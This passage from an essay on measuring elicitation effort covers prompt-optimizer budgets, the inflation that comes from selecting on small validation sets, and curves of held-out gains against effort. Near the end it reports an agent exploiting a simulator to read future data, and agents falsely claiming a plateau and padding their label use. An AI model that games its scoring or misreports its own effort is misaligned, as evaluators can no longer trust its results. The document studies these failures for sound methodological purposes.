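The winning optimizer changed consistently with the number of evaluations. EZR did best overall with few evaluations. It picks the next setting to test by its distance from good and bad settings it has already seen. Differential evolution did best with more, because it combines settings from a population and needs more evaluations to become effective. GEPA and BudgetAPO show a similar pattern, but the tournament left out optimizers based on language models, so its percentages may not carry over to prompt search.

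### Naming the optimizer and reporting several budgets

A defender of budgets can accept all of this evidence and still measure elicitation effort by optimizer budget, as long as evaluators name the optimizer and report results at more than one budget. Ganguly and Menzies reach a similar conclusion about their own field, arguing that budget is a variable to study and that a comparison at one budget may not hold at others.

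The Gemma-4-31B results illustrate what readers gain. The starting prompt scored 65.6%, and the table gives average test scores after optimization.

| Metric calls allowed | 100 | 250 | 300 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BudgetAPO | 68.4% | 71.6% | 71.5% | 71.2% | 71.6% |
| GEPA | 66.6% | 67.1% | 66.9% | 69.6% | 71.9% |

GEPA adds only 1.5 points to this model's score at 250 calls, but its score keeps rising to 71.9% with more calls, which suggests that the search had barely started. BudgetAPO achieves much more than GEPA with a small budget, but the scores at 1,000 calls alone would not show this because the two optimizers are practically equal by then.

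Besides naming the optimizer, the report should identify the model that wrote the prompts and give the settings that determine how the optimizer uses its calls, including the number of validation tasks. It should also state how many runs returned the starting prompt. Counting these runs takes no extra scoring and would have immediately revealed most of the failed 250-call searches.

Testing one optimizer at several budgets can still mislead. On GPT-OSS-20B, an older optimizer called GrIPS, which edits phrases in the starting prompt, scored between 58.5% and 59.6% at every budget from 100 to 500 calls. A reader could easily mistake these steady scores for the model's limit, but BudgetAPO reached 67.0% on the same benchmarks with 150 calls. An evaluator who can run extra searches would often learn more from trying a second optimizer than from testing the first at another budget.

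To choose an optimizer with less effort, Ganguly and Menzies built a lookup table that recommends one based on the budget and two easily measured features of the task. On about 75% of held-out tasks, the recommended optimizer did at least as well as the one that looked best in hindsight. A similar table for prompt optimizers would help evaluators avoid searches that are too small for the optimizer they picked, but someone would first have to run a comparable tournament.

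Reporting several budgets also requires more computation. Separate searches with 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 calls take 1,850 calls in total. With some optimizers, an evaluator could instead run a single 1,000-call search and save the best prompt at each of the earlier points, so that only the final tests of those prompts would be extra. This does not work with aPSF, one of the optimizers in Liu and colleagues' comparison, because it sets the number of validation tasks according to the total budget, with 10 tasks for 100 calls and 50 for 500. The first 100 calls of a 500-call search therefore differ from a 100-call search, and the evaluator would have to run each search separately.

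## The case for reporting validation-set size

An optimizer with a budget of 1,000 metric calls could score 62 candidates on 16 tasks each, or 3 candidates on 256 tasks each. The first search tries more candidates, but luck has far more influence over which one it keeps. Readers need to know the number of validation tasks as well as the budget to tell these searches apart and estimate how much of a reported gain might be luck.

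Researchers have studied this effect mostly to learn how far to trust a selected score. None of them proposes using validation-set size to measure elicitation effort, so the case for doing so is an inference from their results.

### Why the best of many noisy scores is too high

If an optimizer writes 16 new prompts that are all exactly as good as the starting prompt, some will still score higher than it on a small set of tasks and some lower. The optimizer then picks the highest scorer and reports that same score as a gain, although nothing has improved. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that this can happen even though the model never changes.

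The size of the false gain depends on three quantities:

- *n*, the number of validation tasks
- *K*, the number of candidates
- *v*, the per-item variance of the score difference, which measures how much the gap between a candidate and the starting prompt varies from task to task

If every answer is either right or wrong, the difference on a task is +1 when only the candidate gets it right, −1 when only the starting prompt does, and 0 otherwise. A candidate that fixes 5% of tasks and breaks another 5% has an average difference of zero and a *v* of 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1.

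Averaging over *n* tasks reduces the variance to *v*/*n*, so the standard error of the measured gain is √(*v*/*n*). With *v* = 0.1 and 16 tasks, that is √(0.1/16) = 0.079, or 7.9 percentage points.

For a single candidate chosen in advance, errors in the two directions cancel out on average. But an optimizer that keeps the best of *K* candidates also keeps the largest error. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, then

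expected false gain = (expected maximum of *K* standard normals) × √(*v*/*n*).

A standard normal is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of 4 such draws averages about 1.03, the highest of 16 about 1.77, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.24. With *v* = 0.1, the false gains in percentage points are:

| Candidates | 16 tasks | 64 tasks | 256 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
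| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 16 | 14 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 26 | 13 | 6.4 |

A false gain of 26 points on 16 tasks is only about four extra correct answers.

Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the false gain. The number of candidates matters less. Going from 4 to 1,000 candidates roughly triples the false gain, and using ten times as many tasks would cancel that increase.

For the hypothetical evaluator who tried four revisions on 50 tasks, this formula gives an expected false gain of about 4.6 points. If BudgetAPO writes 22 candidates and scores them on 10 tasks, the expected false gain is 19 points.

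### What the formula leaves out

These figures are rough, partly because *v* varies. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) reports values from about 0.03 to 0.2 in experiments with rewritten instructions. For 16 candidates and 16 tasks, that range gives false gains of 8 to 20 points.

Candidates' errors are also correlated. If the starting prompt is unlucky on the validation tasks, every candidate looks good beside it, and rewrites of one prompt tend to succeed on the same tasks. Hu and Tang therefore divide the error into a part that all candidates share and a part specific to each one. Only the specific part affects which candidate wins, and it made up 44% to 60% of the variance in their experiments. Using that part alone reduces the 14-point false gain to between 9 and 11 points. (Another approach is to estimate an effective number of independent candidates.)

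Real differences between candidates also reduce the false gain, because the top scorer is more likely to be the best. Harmful candidates increase it when a search keeps only those that seem to improve on the current prompt. If a rewrite is truly worse than the current prompt by one standard error and the search accepts it anyway, the measured gain overstates the true change by about 1.5 standard errors on average, or 12 points with 16 tasks and *v* = 0.1.

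The formula also assumes fresh tasks for every decision, but most optimizers reuse the same ones. After the first round, the current prompt has been selected for its score on those tasks, so that score is probably too high. A new candidate has to beat this inflated score, so luck may inflate later gains less than the formula predicts.

Hu and Tang tested this with a fuller version of the model that allows for shared errors and harmful rewrites. With 16 tasks, it predicted that rewrites accepted in the first round would overstate their gains by 9.0 points on average, and the actual figure was 9.1. For rewrites accepted after an earlier winner, it predicted 9.7 points, but the actual figure was 5.2. Even in the first round, where the averages nearly matched, the model had errors of several points on individual tasks.

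Errors in later rounds are smaller but still add up, so the average overstatement rose from 7.6 points in the first three rounds to 13.6 in the last ten. The formula is therefore useful for judging whether a two-point gain on 16 tasks is meaningful, but not for correcting a published score.

### Sixteen validation tasks against 256

Hu and Tang ran a simple loop in which a small Qwen model improves its own instruction. In each of 20 rounds, the model receives the current instruction and four tasks it failed, then writes four new versions of the instruction. The software scores them on the validation set and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 items that the loop never used.

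They wrote down their main hypotheses, then ran the loop eight times each with 16, 64 and 256 validation items. The failed tasks shown to the model came from a separate pool, so a larger validation set improved the measurements without giving the model more information. They used TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K.

| Model and task | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 256 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
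|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final instruction's validation score was 13 to 20 points above its held-out accuracy with 16 validation items, and 1 to 5 points above with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in every row except Banking77, where it narrowly missed significance.

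The held-out gains matter more for elicitation. On TREC, loops with the larger validation set found much better instructions, so using the small set had understated what the model could do, as well as exaggerating the improvement. On GSM8K, the difference in held-out gain was small enough to be chance, and no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points. A larger validation set can only help an optimizer recognize good rewrites that the model has written.

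The larger set also required 16 times as many metric calls. Each loop scored up to 80 rewrites, which takes up to 1,280 calls with 16 items and 20,480 with 256. Hu and Tang tried to get similar benefits from small sets by using stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, such as a significance test. None of the rules reliably improved whole runs. With 16 items, the significance test almost never accepted a rewrite and missed 7 to 12 points of real improvement on TREC.

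### The same test with GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang then ran GEPA and MIPROv2 using a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, to answer the tasks. The larger Qwen3.8-27B wrote the prompts. The table gives GEPA's average gains over the starting prompt, in percentage points, after 1,000 metric calls.

| Task | Validation items | Gain on validation items | Gain on held-out items |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
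| | 256 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| | 256 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| | 256 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

A report based on the 16-item validation scores would have claimed an 18.8-point improvement on Banking77 when the real one was about one point. (Agrawal and colleagues reported GEPA's results on separate test sets, so this does not cast doubt on their published gains.)

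Unlike the simple loop, GEPA did not find better prompts with more validation items. Its budget was fixed, so it could try fewer candidates when the validation set was larger. After 2,250 calls, it had accumulated 91 candidates with 16 items and 9 with 256, but the held-out gains on TREC were almost the same, at 18.5 and 19.0 points. With the smaller set, trying more candidates seems to have made up for choosing among them less reliably.

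MIPROv2 ran 24 trials using 16 instructions it had written beforehand, so a larger validation set did not reduce the number of attempts. On TREC, its held-out gain was 11.4 points with 256 validation items and 5.8 with 16. On Banking77, the runs with 16 items returned prompts that were on average 1.6 points worse than the starting prompt, although their validation scores implied a gain of 5 points. In three of the ten runs with 16 items, six to nine candidates tied for the top score, and MIPROv2 kept the first, which was the starting prompt.

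The problem persisted when the search started from a good prompt, and evaluators often start from one that has worked before. When Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from its own best prompts with 16 validation items, the reported gains were 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points, respectively.

The MIPROv2 runs also show why inflation and overstatement can differ. On TREC, the starting prompt's score on a 16-item set ranged from 30 points below its held-out accuracy to 7 points above it. When the starting score is that far too low, the reported gain can be far too large even if the final prompt's inflation is small. A report that claims an improvement therefore needs held-out scores for both the starting and final configurations.

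### Gains that shrank or reversed

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* compared GEPA with SkillOpt, which edits a file of written advice for the model and keeps an edit only if the validation score improves. The benchmarks were HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and MATH-500, which tests math. The researchers also estimated how large a gain luck could produce. They took the actual task-by-task differences, removed the average gain, flipped signs at random and kept the best of several simulated candidates.

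These are the results for the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, in points:

| Search | Validation tasks | Candidates scored | Typical gain from luck | Validation gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | 2.6 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | 5.9 | 0.8 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 50 | 20 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 100 | 3 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 4.4 |

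Only one gain was clearly larger than luck would produce, and it was also the only one that held up on new tasks. SkillOpt and GEPA both reported gains of 6.0 points on MATH-500, and readers could not have told from that figure alone that GEPA's gain was mostly real and SkillOpt's was not. Knowing the number of validation tasks and candidates would have given them good reason to trust GEPA's result more.

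A large validation gain can still be misleading. With the second model, Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt raised the HotpotQA validation score from 62.0 to 77.6, but the held-out score fell by 3.2 points. The researchers therefore advise against using their estimate as a threshold for accepting gains.

A validation score can also be too high because the optimizer copied answers into the prompt. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) separated this effect from that of selection in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. They used GEPA to improve an agent that searches documents and writes reports with citations. GEPA had 24 training and 24 validation tasks, and the test set had 500 tasks on different topics.

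GEPA produced six rewrites within 240 metric calls. The best one raised the validation score by 0.202 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised the held-out score by only 0.079. Lumer and colleagues conclude that the gap came from selection on a small sample with a noisy judge, not from copied answers. Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of answers to training questions, but the prompt gained only 0.090 even on the exact questions whose answers it might contain.

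The formula supports this conclusion. Using a *v* of about 0.1, which the test results imply, it gives a false gain of about 0.08 for six rewrites and 24 tasks. The actual overstatement was 0.12. Two more runs with the same setup had overstatements of 0.16 and 0.03, so validation-set size predicts the typical error much better than the error in a particular run.

Lumer and colleagues also scored every answer three times. The gap between validation and held-out gains did not shrink, although two runs per setup are too few to rule out a benefit. Repeated scoring reduces noise from the judge, but it does not make 24 tasks more representative of the tasks the agent might face. A report should therefore give the number of different validation tasks separately from the number of times each answer was scored.

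### Fewer tasks or fewer candidates

Borthwick and colleagues found that larger validation sets were not always better with a fixed budget of 1,500 evaluations. Within that budget, GEPA could try about 13 candidates with 100 validation tasks, but only about 7 with 200.

| Benchmark | GEPA, 200 tasks | GEPA, 100 tasks | Autoresearch, 200 tasks | Autoresearch, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) | 57.5% | 58.5% | 50.2% | 54.2% |
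| Text2SQL (database queries) | 57.2% | 60.4% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| DocFinQA (financial questions) | 37.9% | 40.0% | 45.9% | 48.2% |

The smaller set gave better test scores in all six comparisons, and in two more on a scheduling task. If each comparison were a coin toss, all eight would favor the smaller set once in 256 tries. Some individual differences are small enough to be chance, but the pattern is probably real for this budget.

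With *v* = 0.1, the formula gives a false gain of about 3.0 points for 7 candidates on 200 tasks and 5.3 points for 13 candidates on 100 tasks. The smaller validation set led to better agents but made their validation scores less trustworthy.

Borthwick and colleagues argue that the best validation set for a tight budget may have close to zero tasks. Their optimizer, RoboPhD, has no validation set. It compares three agents at a time on 20 random training tasks and keeps a running rating of each, as in chess. The comparisons are noisy, and in their calculation for agents with true accuracies of 68%, 69% and 70%, the best agent came first in fewer than half of the rounds. But the ratings combine evidence from many rounds, and the same evaluations also provide feedback on what went wrong to the model that writes new agents.

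For a search like this, reporting a validation-set size of zero would be accurate but unhelpful. Readers would need to know how many tasks each agent had attempted when the software selected the best agent.

An evaluator does not have to use the same number of tasks throughout a search. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, distinguish between feedback during the search, which only has to point toward better scaffolds, and final selection, which has to separate close competitors. Their method, EvalAlloc, works in three stages:

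1. It scores the first 10 scaffolds on all 300 validation tasks and identifies the tasks that best distinguish between scaffolds.
2. It scores each later scaffold on only 60 tasks, 54 of which are the same for every scaffold, and estimates the rest of its score with a statistical model.
3. After the search, it scores the leading scaffolds on more and more tasks, dropping the weaker ones as it goes, until the last eight have faced all 300.

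Comparisons between scaffolds are more precise when the scaffolds run on mostly the same tasks. If two scaffolds both fail the hard tasks, those tasks lower both scores equally and don't affect the difference between them. In replays of earlier searches, scaffolds within 3 points of each other came out in the right order 73% of the time when they shared the most informative tasks, compared with 67% when each had its own sample of informative tasks.

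Across four benchmarks and two search programs, EvalAlloc used about half as many metric calls as scoring every scaffold on all 300 tasks. Its average test scores were 70.8% and 72.3% with the two programs, compared with 69.7% and 70.9% for full scoring. Three runs per setting are too few to show that EvalAlloc is better, but its averages were no lower with fewer calls. When Luo and colleagues removed the final selection stage, the average score fell by 1.7 points.

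An evaluator who used EvalAlloc could truthfully report 300 validation tasks, although most scaffolds were tested on only 60. She should give both numbers and explain how the software chose the finalists.

### A trustworthy score from a search that barely happened

Readers can use validation-set size to judge how far to trust a selected score, but it doesn't measure how hard anyone searched. An evaluator could write one new prompt, score it on 10,000 tasks and stop. Her score would be very precise, but readers would have no reason to think it was close to the best the model could do.

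When the budget is fixed, a larger validation set can mean fewer attempts at writing a prompt. In Hu and Tang's GEPA runs with 1,000 metric calls, the prompt-writing model made an average of 38 to 45 attempts with 16 validation items, depending on the task, and only 3 to 5 with 256. A reader who took the larger validation set as a sign of greater effort would have ranked these searches in the wrong order.

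If a report gives the number of candidates as well as the number of tasks, readers can estimate the false gain and see how many attempts the search made. But the attempts may all be variations on the same idea. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, the starting prompt and every alternative got the same 49 of 120 held-out examples wrong. One of the prompts solved every example that any alternative could solve. A larger development set would have made it easier to identify this prompt, but those 49 examples would still have been wrong.

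Validation-set size is relevant to thoroughness when it limits the search. If an optimizer tries 80 rewrites but has too few validation items to identify the better ones, some of its effort is wasted, as in the TREC loops with 16 items. A very small validation set therefore gives readers reason to suspect that the search tried a better configuration but failed to select it. A large set removes that worry but doesn't show that the search tried enough candidates.

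### What a fresh test set fixes

An evaluator can avoid most of these calculations by scoring the final configuration once on tasks that had no role in the search. That score isn't biased by how many candidates the optimizer tried, how correlated their errors were, or how often it reused the validation tasks.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends dividing the data into three separate sets:

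- an exploratory set of perhaps 2 to 5 items, for trying things by hand and reading the model's answers
- a tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the items, for choosing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20% to 30%, for the final score only

The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of items usually matters more. In a benchmark of 150 tasks, those percentages would leave only 30 to 45 for the final score. If the model gets about half of them right, the standard error is 7 to 9 percentage points, compared with 5 for the 100 test tasks that the hypothetical evaluator set aside.

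The tuning set may also be much larger than the validation set. With the 80–20 split that GEPA's documentation recommends, only 60 of 300 tuning tasks would be used to choose the winner, and 60 is the number that matters for judging selection.

Even a modest test set can correct a badly inflated result. In loops with 16 validation items, Hu and Tang re-estimated the gain by scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 unused items, which took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of the search budget. The new estimate removed the average bias and reduced the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still about as large as the average real gain in those loops, and detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items. Hu and Tang therefore recommend reporting the held-out score with its standard error, next to the score used for selection.

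The evaluator also has to limit how often she uses the test set. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI judges that check clinical notes, describes prompt searches that gained 5 to 7 points on 20 consultations but nothing on 47 held-out ones. It recommends scoring the starting prompt on the held-out set before the search, then scoring the winning prompt there once at the end. An evaluator who instead tests five finalists on the test set and reports the best is using it as another validation set.

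*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIREN, a method for evaluators who still have several finalists when the search ends. The evaluator freezes the shortlist and randomly splits a fresh set of tasks in half. Scores on one half determine how much weight each finalist gets, and only scores on the other half count toward the result. SIREN averages the results over ten such splits. It calculates a confidence interval by randomly reweighting the tasks, without rerunning the search.

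Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN with 11 models on math and law questions. The best finalist's score on the fresh tasks was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the search tool, while SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of it.

However, this comparison makes SIREN look more useful than it is, because the reference value uses SIREN's own weighting rule. Under the default settings, a finalist with 40% accuracy gets only about 5% more weight than one with 35%. The reference is therefore close to the average of the whole shortlist, and the best finalist should beat it even without luck. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the quantity it was meant to estimate, the average errors were almost the same, at 0.22 points for the best finalist's score and 0.24 for SIREN. An evaluator who wants to report one configuration would probably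 gain more from a larger test set than from SIREN. SIREN's statistical guarantees also cover only the frozen shortlist, not what another search might find.

A held-out score can still be too high if the test tasks resemble the development tasks more than real use does. Lumer and colleagues found a gain of 0.112 on new questions about the training topics and 0.079 on unfamiliar topics. Flaws in the scoring software can also inflate the score. While Borthwick and colleagues were developing their experiments, Autoresearch found a way to read future data from inside a scheduling simulator, and its score rose well above that of any legitimate solution. This kind of trick can work just as well on held-out tasks, so the evaluator has to find it by reading what the agent did.

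A low held-out score is also ambiguous. In Hu and Tang's TREC loops, the 1.5B model gained 13.7 points on held-out items when the loop had 16 validation items, and 24.2 points when it had 256. Both results are sound measurements of the instructions the loops returned, but a reader who saw only the first would not know that the same loop, with the same number of rewrites, could find instructions that scored 10 points higher.

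## The case for reporting gains against effort

A plot of held-out performance against effort shows whether a search was still improving when its budget ran out, which a final score does not. Two searches with the same budget and validation set might both end at 60%. One might have reached that score halfway through and gained nothing afterward, while the other was still gaining two points with every 100 metric calls at the end. In the second case, 60% is probably too low an estimate of what the model can do.

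A curve of gains against effort still needs a unit of effort for its horizontal axis, such as metric calls, tokens or hours. Researchers have explicitly argued for such curves since 2019, but their aim was to compare machine-learning methods fairly, and applying their argument to elicitation is mostly an inference. AISI comes close to this view in its reports on AI trends. According to *Frontier Lag*, it treats any one benchmark result in these reports as a snapshot and gives more weight to how results change across models and elicitation methods.

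### The expected best score after a number of trials

*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) is about hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that researchers choose before they train a model. Researchers often tried many settings and published the test score of the best one without saying how many they had tried. Of the 50 papers it sampled from a 2018 conference, only 10% gave the number of trials.

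One proposal is to report the expected best validation score after *n* trials, for every *n* up to the number of trials run. Researchers can calculate this from the scores they already have, so it takes no extra runs.

Suppose she has tried five random settings, which scored 50, 54, 56, 60 and 70. One trial would be expected to score the average, 58. For two trials, she imagines drawing two of the five scores at random, possibly the same one twice, and keeping the higher. The result is 70 unless both draws miss it, so its probability is 1 − (4/5)² = 36%. In general,

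expected best of *n* = sum over all scores *v* of *v* × [P(score ≤ *v*)ⁿ − P(score < *v*)ⁿ].

For two trials, this gives 0.04 × 50 + 0.12 × 54 + 0.20 × 56 + 0.28 × 60 + 0.36 × 70 = 61.7.

| Trials | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing with repeats | 58.0 | 61.7 | 63.9 | 65.3 | 66.4 |
| Drawing without repeats | 58.0 | 62.6 | 65.6 | 68.0 | 70.0 |

The second row uses a correction from Tang, Lee and colleagues (*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, 2020). They proved that drawing with repeats makes the estimate too low on average, because some of the imagined trials draw the same score again.

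Dodge and colleagues used their curves to show that the better method can depend on the budget. They ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression (a simple statistical method) and a small neural network on the task of sorting movie reviews into five grades. The network's best validation score was slightly higher, 40.5% against 39.8%, so conventional reporting would have ranked it first. But for budgets up to about ten trials, logistic regression had the higher expected score. They also estimated how much tuning went into published results. One well-known reading-comprehension model needed 55 random trials, or 18 days on a graphics processor, before its expected score matched the published one, and the original paper hadn't mentioned any search.

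### Adapting the curve to elicitation

The formula assumes that trials are independent, as they are when software picks settings at random. OPRO and GEPA use earlier scores to write later prompts, so each candidate depends on the ones before it, and an evaluator can't shuffle the candidates to estimate what a shorter search would have found. She has to save the best configuration so far at several points during the search, then repeat the whole search a few times to see how much the curve varies.

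She also has to plot a different score from Dodge and colleagues, who used validation scores. Selection inflates those scores, so a curve like theirs can keep rising even when the new candidates are no better than the old ones. She could instead save five configurations during the search and score each on her 100 held-out tasks after it ends, which would take 500 metric calls. She should still report the final configuration's score, not the highest score on the curve.

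Even then, small gains would be hard to see. If the per-item difference between two configurations has a variance of 0.1, the standard error of the mean difference on 100 tasks is about 3.2 points. Part of the curve could easily look flat despite a real gain of three points.

This uncertainty has already misled people who use tuning curves. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, compared two text classifiers using different samples of 25 trials from the same data. Whether one classifier ever overtook the other depended on the sample. Bootstrapping, the usual way to estimate uncertainty by resampling the data, is unreliable here. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time by the twentieth trial. Lourie and colleagues developed bands that contain the entire true curve with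 a stated probability, but these also assume independent trials, so repeated searches are still the safest option for GEPA or a coding agent.

### Prompts, optimizers and rankings

Readers can learn from even a rough comparison of scores at different levels of effort, as a large Stanford study shows. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) combined DSPy with HELM, a benchmarking framework that usually gives every model the same fixed prompt. They tested six models, all now well behind the frontier, on seven benchmarks of reasoning, math and medicine.

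| Method | Average score | Extra prompt tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| HELM's standard prompt | 60.5% | 0 |
| The same instruction in DSPy's format | 61.4% | 138 |
| Chain of thought | 66.2% | 164 |
| Two optimizers, BFRS and MIPROv2 | 66.3% | 1,741 and 1,816 |

BFRS tries random sets of worked examples and keeps the set with the best validation score. It ran 16 trials on validation sets of at most 100 tasks, so a search could take up to 1,600 metric calls, plus those needed to collect the examples. Nearly all of the gain came from asking the model to reason step by step, which took no metric calls.

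When each model used its best prompting method, scores rose by an average of 6 percentage points and the ranking of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a test of reasoning across many subjects, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1% to 76.3% with the standard prompt, but Claude led by 80.6% to 78.4% with each model's best method. The best-method scores are slightly inflated because Aali and colleagues picked the best method by its score on the test tasks. Chain of thought alone, which involves no such choice, raised the average score by 5.7 points.

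Some models still improved with further prompt optimization once they were reasoning step by step, although the average doesn't show it. When Aali and colleagues tried GEPA on MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o scored 73.2%, compared with 67.6% for chain of thought and 71.1% for the better of the two main optimizers. GEPA did worse than chain of thought for four of the other five models. On a separate test of following instructions, the small model Qwen3 4B scored 75.3% with chain of thought and 78.8% with MIPROv2. Each search ran only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but the point at which more effort stopped raising scores evidently depended on the model, the task and the optimizer.

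*Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2025) found larger gains from optimizers. The researchers tested five anonymous models from 2024 on eight datasets, five of them internal to the software company SAP. For each model, an optimizer called TextGrad took up to 24 steps and checked each new instruction on at most 100 validation tasks.

The new rankings correlated weakly with the old, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.23. With a light MIPRO search that also added worked examples, run on three of the datasets, the average tau was 0.36. On GSM8K, the starting prompt already told the models to work step by step, yet optimizing the instruction raised the average score by 5.5 points. One model went from 81.3% to 93.0% and from the middle of the ranking to the top. At least some of its gain came from format, because the scoring program took the last number in the response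 as the answer and the optimized prompt made the model end with the right number.

Some of the reshuffling is probably due to chance. The five starting scores on GSM8K were within 4.4 points of each other, and each has a standard error of about two points. Sadjoli and colleagues did not repeat any searches, and for one dataset they tested on all 56 examples, including those used for optimization. They also report only the scores before and after optimization, so readers can see that the default prompt was inadequate for several models but can't tell whether the scores were still rising at step 24.

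### What a flat curve leaves open

The curves that Dodge and colleagues proposed level off partly because of how they are calculated, so a flat curve doesn't necessarily mean that further effort would be wasted. In the example with five trials, no point can be higher than 70, the best score observed, even if a sixth trial would have scored 90. Dodge and colleagues warn that their curve will appear to level off as it approaches the best observed score, and they make no claims about larger budgets.

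A curve of held-out scores from real searches has no such ceiling, but it describes only the optimizer that produced it. In Liu and colleagues' tests, for example, GrIPS's scores stayed flat while BudgetAPO scored several points higher. The search may also have stopped finding improvements because of how the evaluator set it up.

Fulcrum's *Inverse Rubric Optimization* describes a task that makes this easier to study. An agent writes a prompt that a second model uses to compose poems, and a third model judges the poems by a rubric the agent can't see. The agent learns what the judge rewards by submitting prompts and reading the scores, and each scored poem uses up one label from a fixed budget. The agent's final prompt is then scored on new poem topics. Scores are normalized so that 0 corresponds to a prompt with no guidance and 1 to a prompt written with the rubric in view, although a very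 good prompt can exceed 1.

Agents generally did better with more labels but left many unused. Fable 5 beat all the other models when labels were scarce, but it did not improve at the largest budget, which Fulcrum calls a plateau. At that budget, it scored about the same as the older Opus 4.6.

In follow-up experiments in June 2026, researchers from the same group changed the agent's prompt and scaffold to see whether such runs were near their limit. Most of the experiments used Opus 4.6 as the agent, with budgets from 100 to 10,000 labels. The researchers told the agent that the task was learnable and that near-perfect scores were possible. They also added a handoff. When the agent submitted its work, the software replaced it with a fresh copy, which received the saved prompt, a summary from its predecessor and all the earlier results. Together, the two changes roughly doubled the score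 at every budget.

Telling the agent to continue worked much less well. In the "work harder" runs, the software intercepted each submission and asked for further improvement. In 13 of 15 such runs with a budget of 10,000 labels, the agent eventually claimed that it had reached a plateau or exhausted its options, and it stopped requesting labels with, on average, more than half of its budget left. Agents with the same budget reached higher scores after handoffs, so these claims are poor evidence that no better prompt could be found.

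Forcing the agent to use its labels did not solve the problem either. In another version, the final test unlocked only after the agent had used 95% of its label budget. Agents responded by rescoring their existing prompts on very large batches of poems. A plot of these runs would extend almost to 10,000 labels and look flat near the end, but the agents had mostly stopped searching.

The choice of axis affects the conclusion too. With 1,000 labels, runs that regularly cleared the agent's context improved faster per label than runs with the new prompt alone, but they also used about 2.4 times as many tokens. Per token, both kinds of run improved at about the same rate, and the runs with cleared contexts lasted longer. Plotting gains against labels alone would suggest that the agent learned more from each poem, without showing that it also did more thinking about each one.

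Writing poems for a hidden judge is an unusual task, and the doubling may not carry over to other tasks. The encouraging prompt also included the information that a near-perfect score was possible, which an evaluator rarely knows. But the result shows that a curve can flatten before elicitation is sufficient. This is especially relevant to automated searches in which a coding agent decides when to stop.

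### Testing the search on a model with a known ability

A flat curve would be more convincing if the evaluator knew how often her procedure levels off too early. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a way to calculate what a failed elicitation is worth. Let *q*₁ be the probability that the procedure elicits harmful behavior if the model has the dangerous capability, and *q*₀ the probability that it does so if the model lacks it. The evidence from a failure, in bits, is

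|log₂[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]|.

Suppose the procedure never raises a false alarm, so *q*₀ = 0. If it finds the capability in 90% of models that have it, a failure provides 3.3 bits of evidence and divides the odds of the capability by ten. If it finds the capability in only 20% of them, a failure provides 0.3 bits and reduces the odds by a fifth, even though both procedures could produce equally flat curves.

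To estimate *q*₁, an evaluator needs a reference model known to have the capability. She can run the same search on it, with the same budget and stopping rule, and count how often the search succeeds. Ten runs would distinguish a procedure that nearly always works from one that rarely does. The estimate applies to a new model only if that model responds similarly to the search, and a suitable reference model may not exist when the capability is new.

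### METR's declaration and retrospective check

Under METR's 2024 guidelines, which don't depend on a curve, researchers end an evaluation by declaring that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. In other words, they don't expect another team to score significantly higher on the test tasks. They also declare that any safety margin they have added is large enough to cover possible gains from better elicitation, larger scale or more time.

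METR wants these declarations assessed later. Ideally, another team would try to improve the score significantly, and the evaluators would compare their projections with agents' future performance.

A second team has an advantage over a curve because it brings its own ideas. If the hypothetical evaluator's score levels off at 51% because her scaffold can't open spreadsheets, more runs of the same search may never reveal the problem, while a newcomer might notice it on the first day. The retests of Meta's cybersecurity evaluations show how much a fresh attempt can find.

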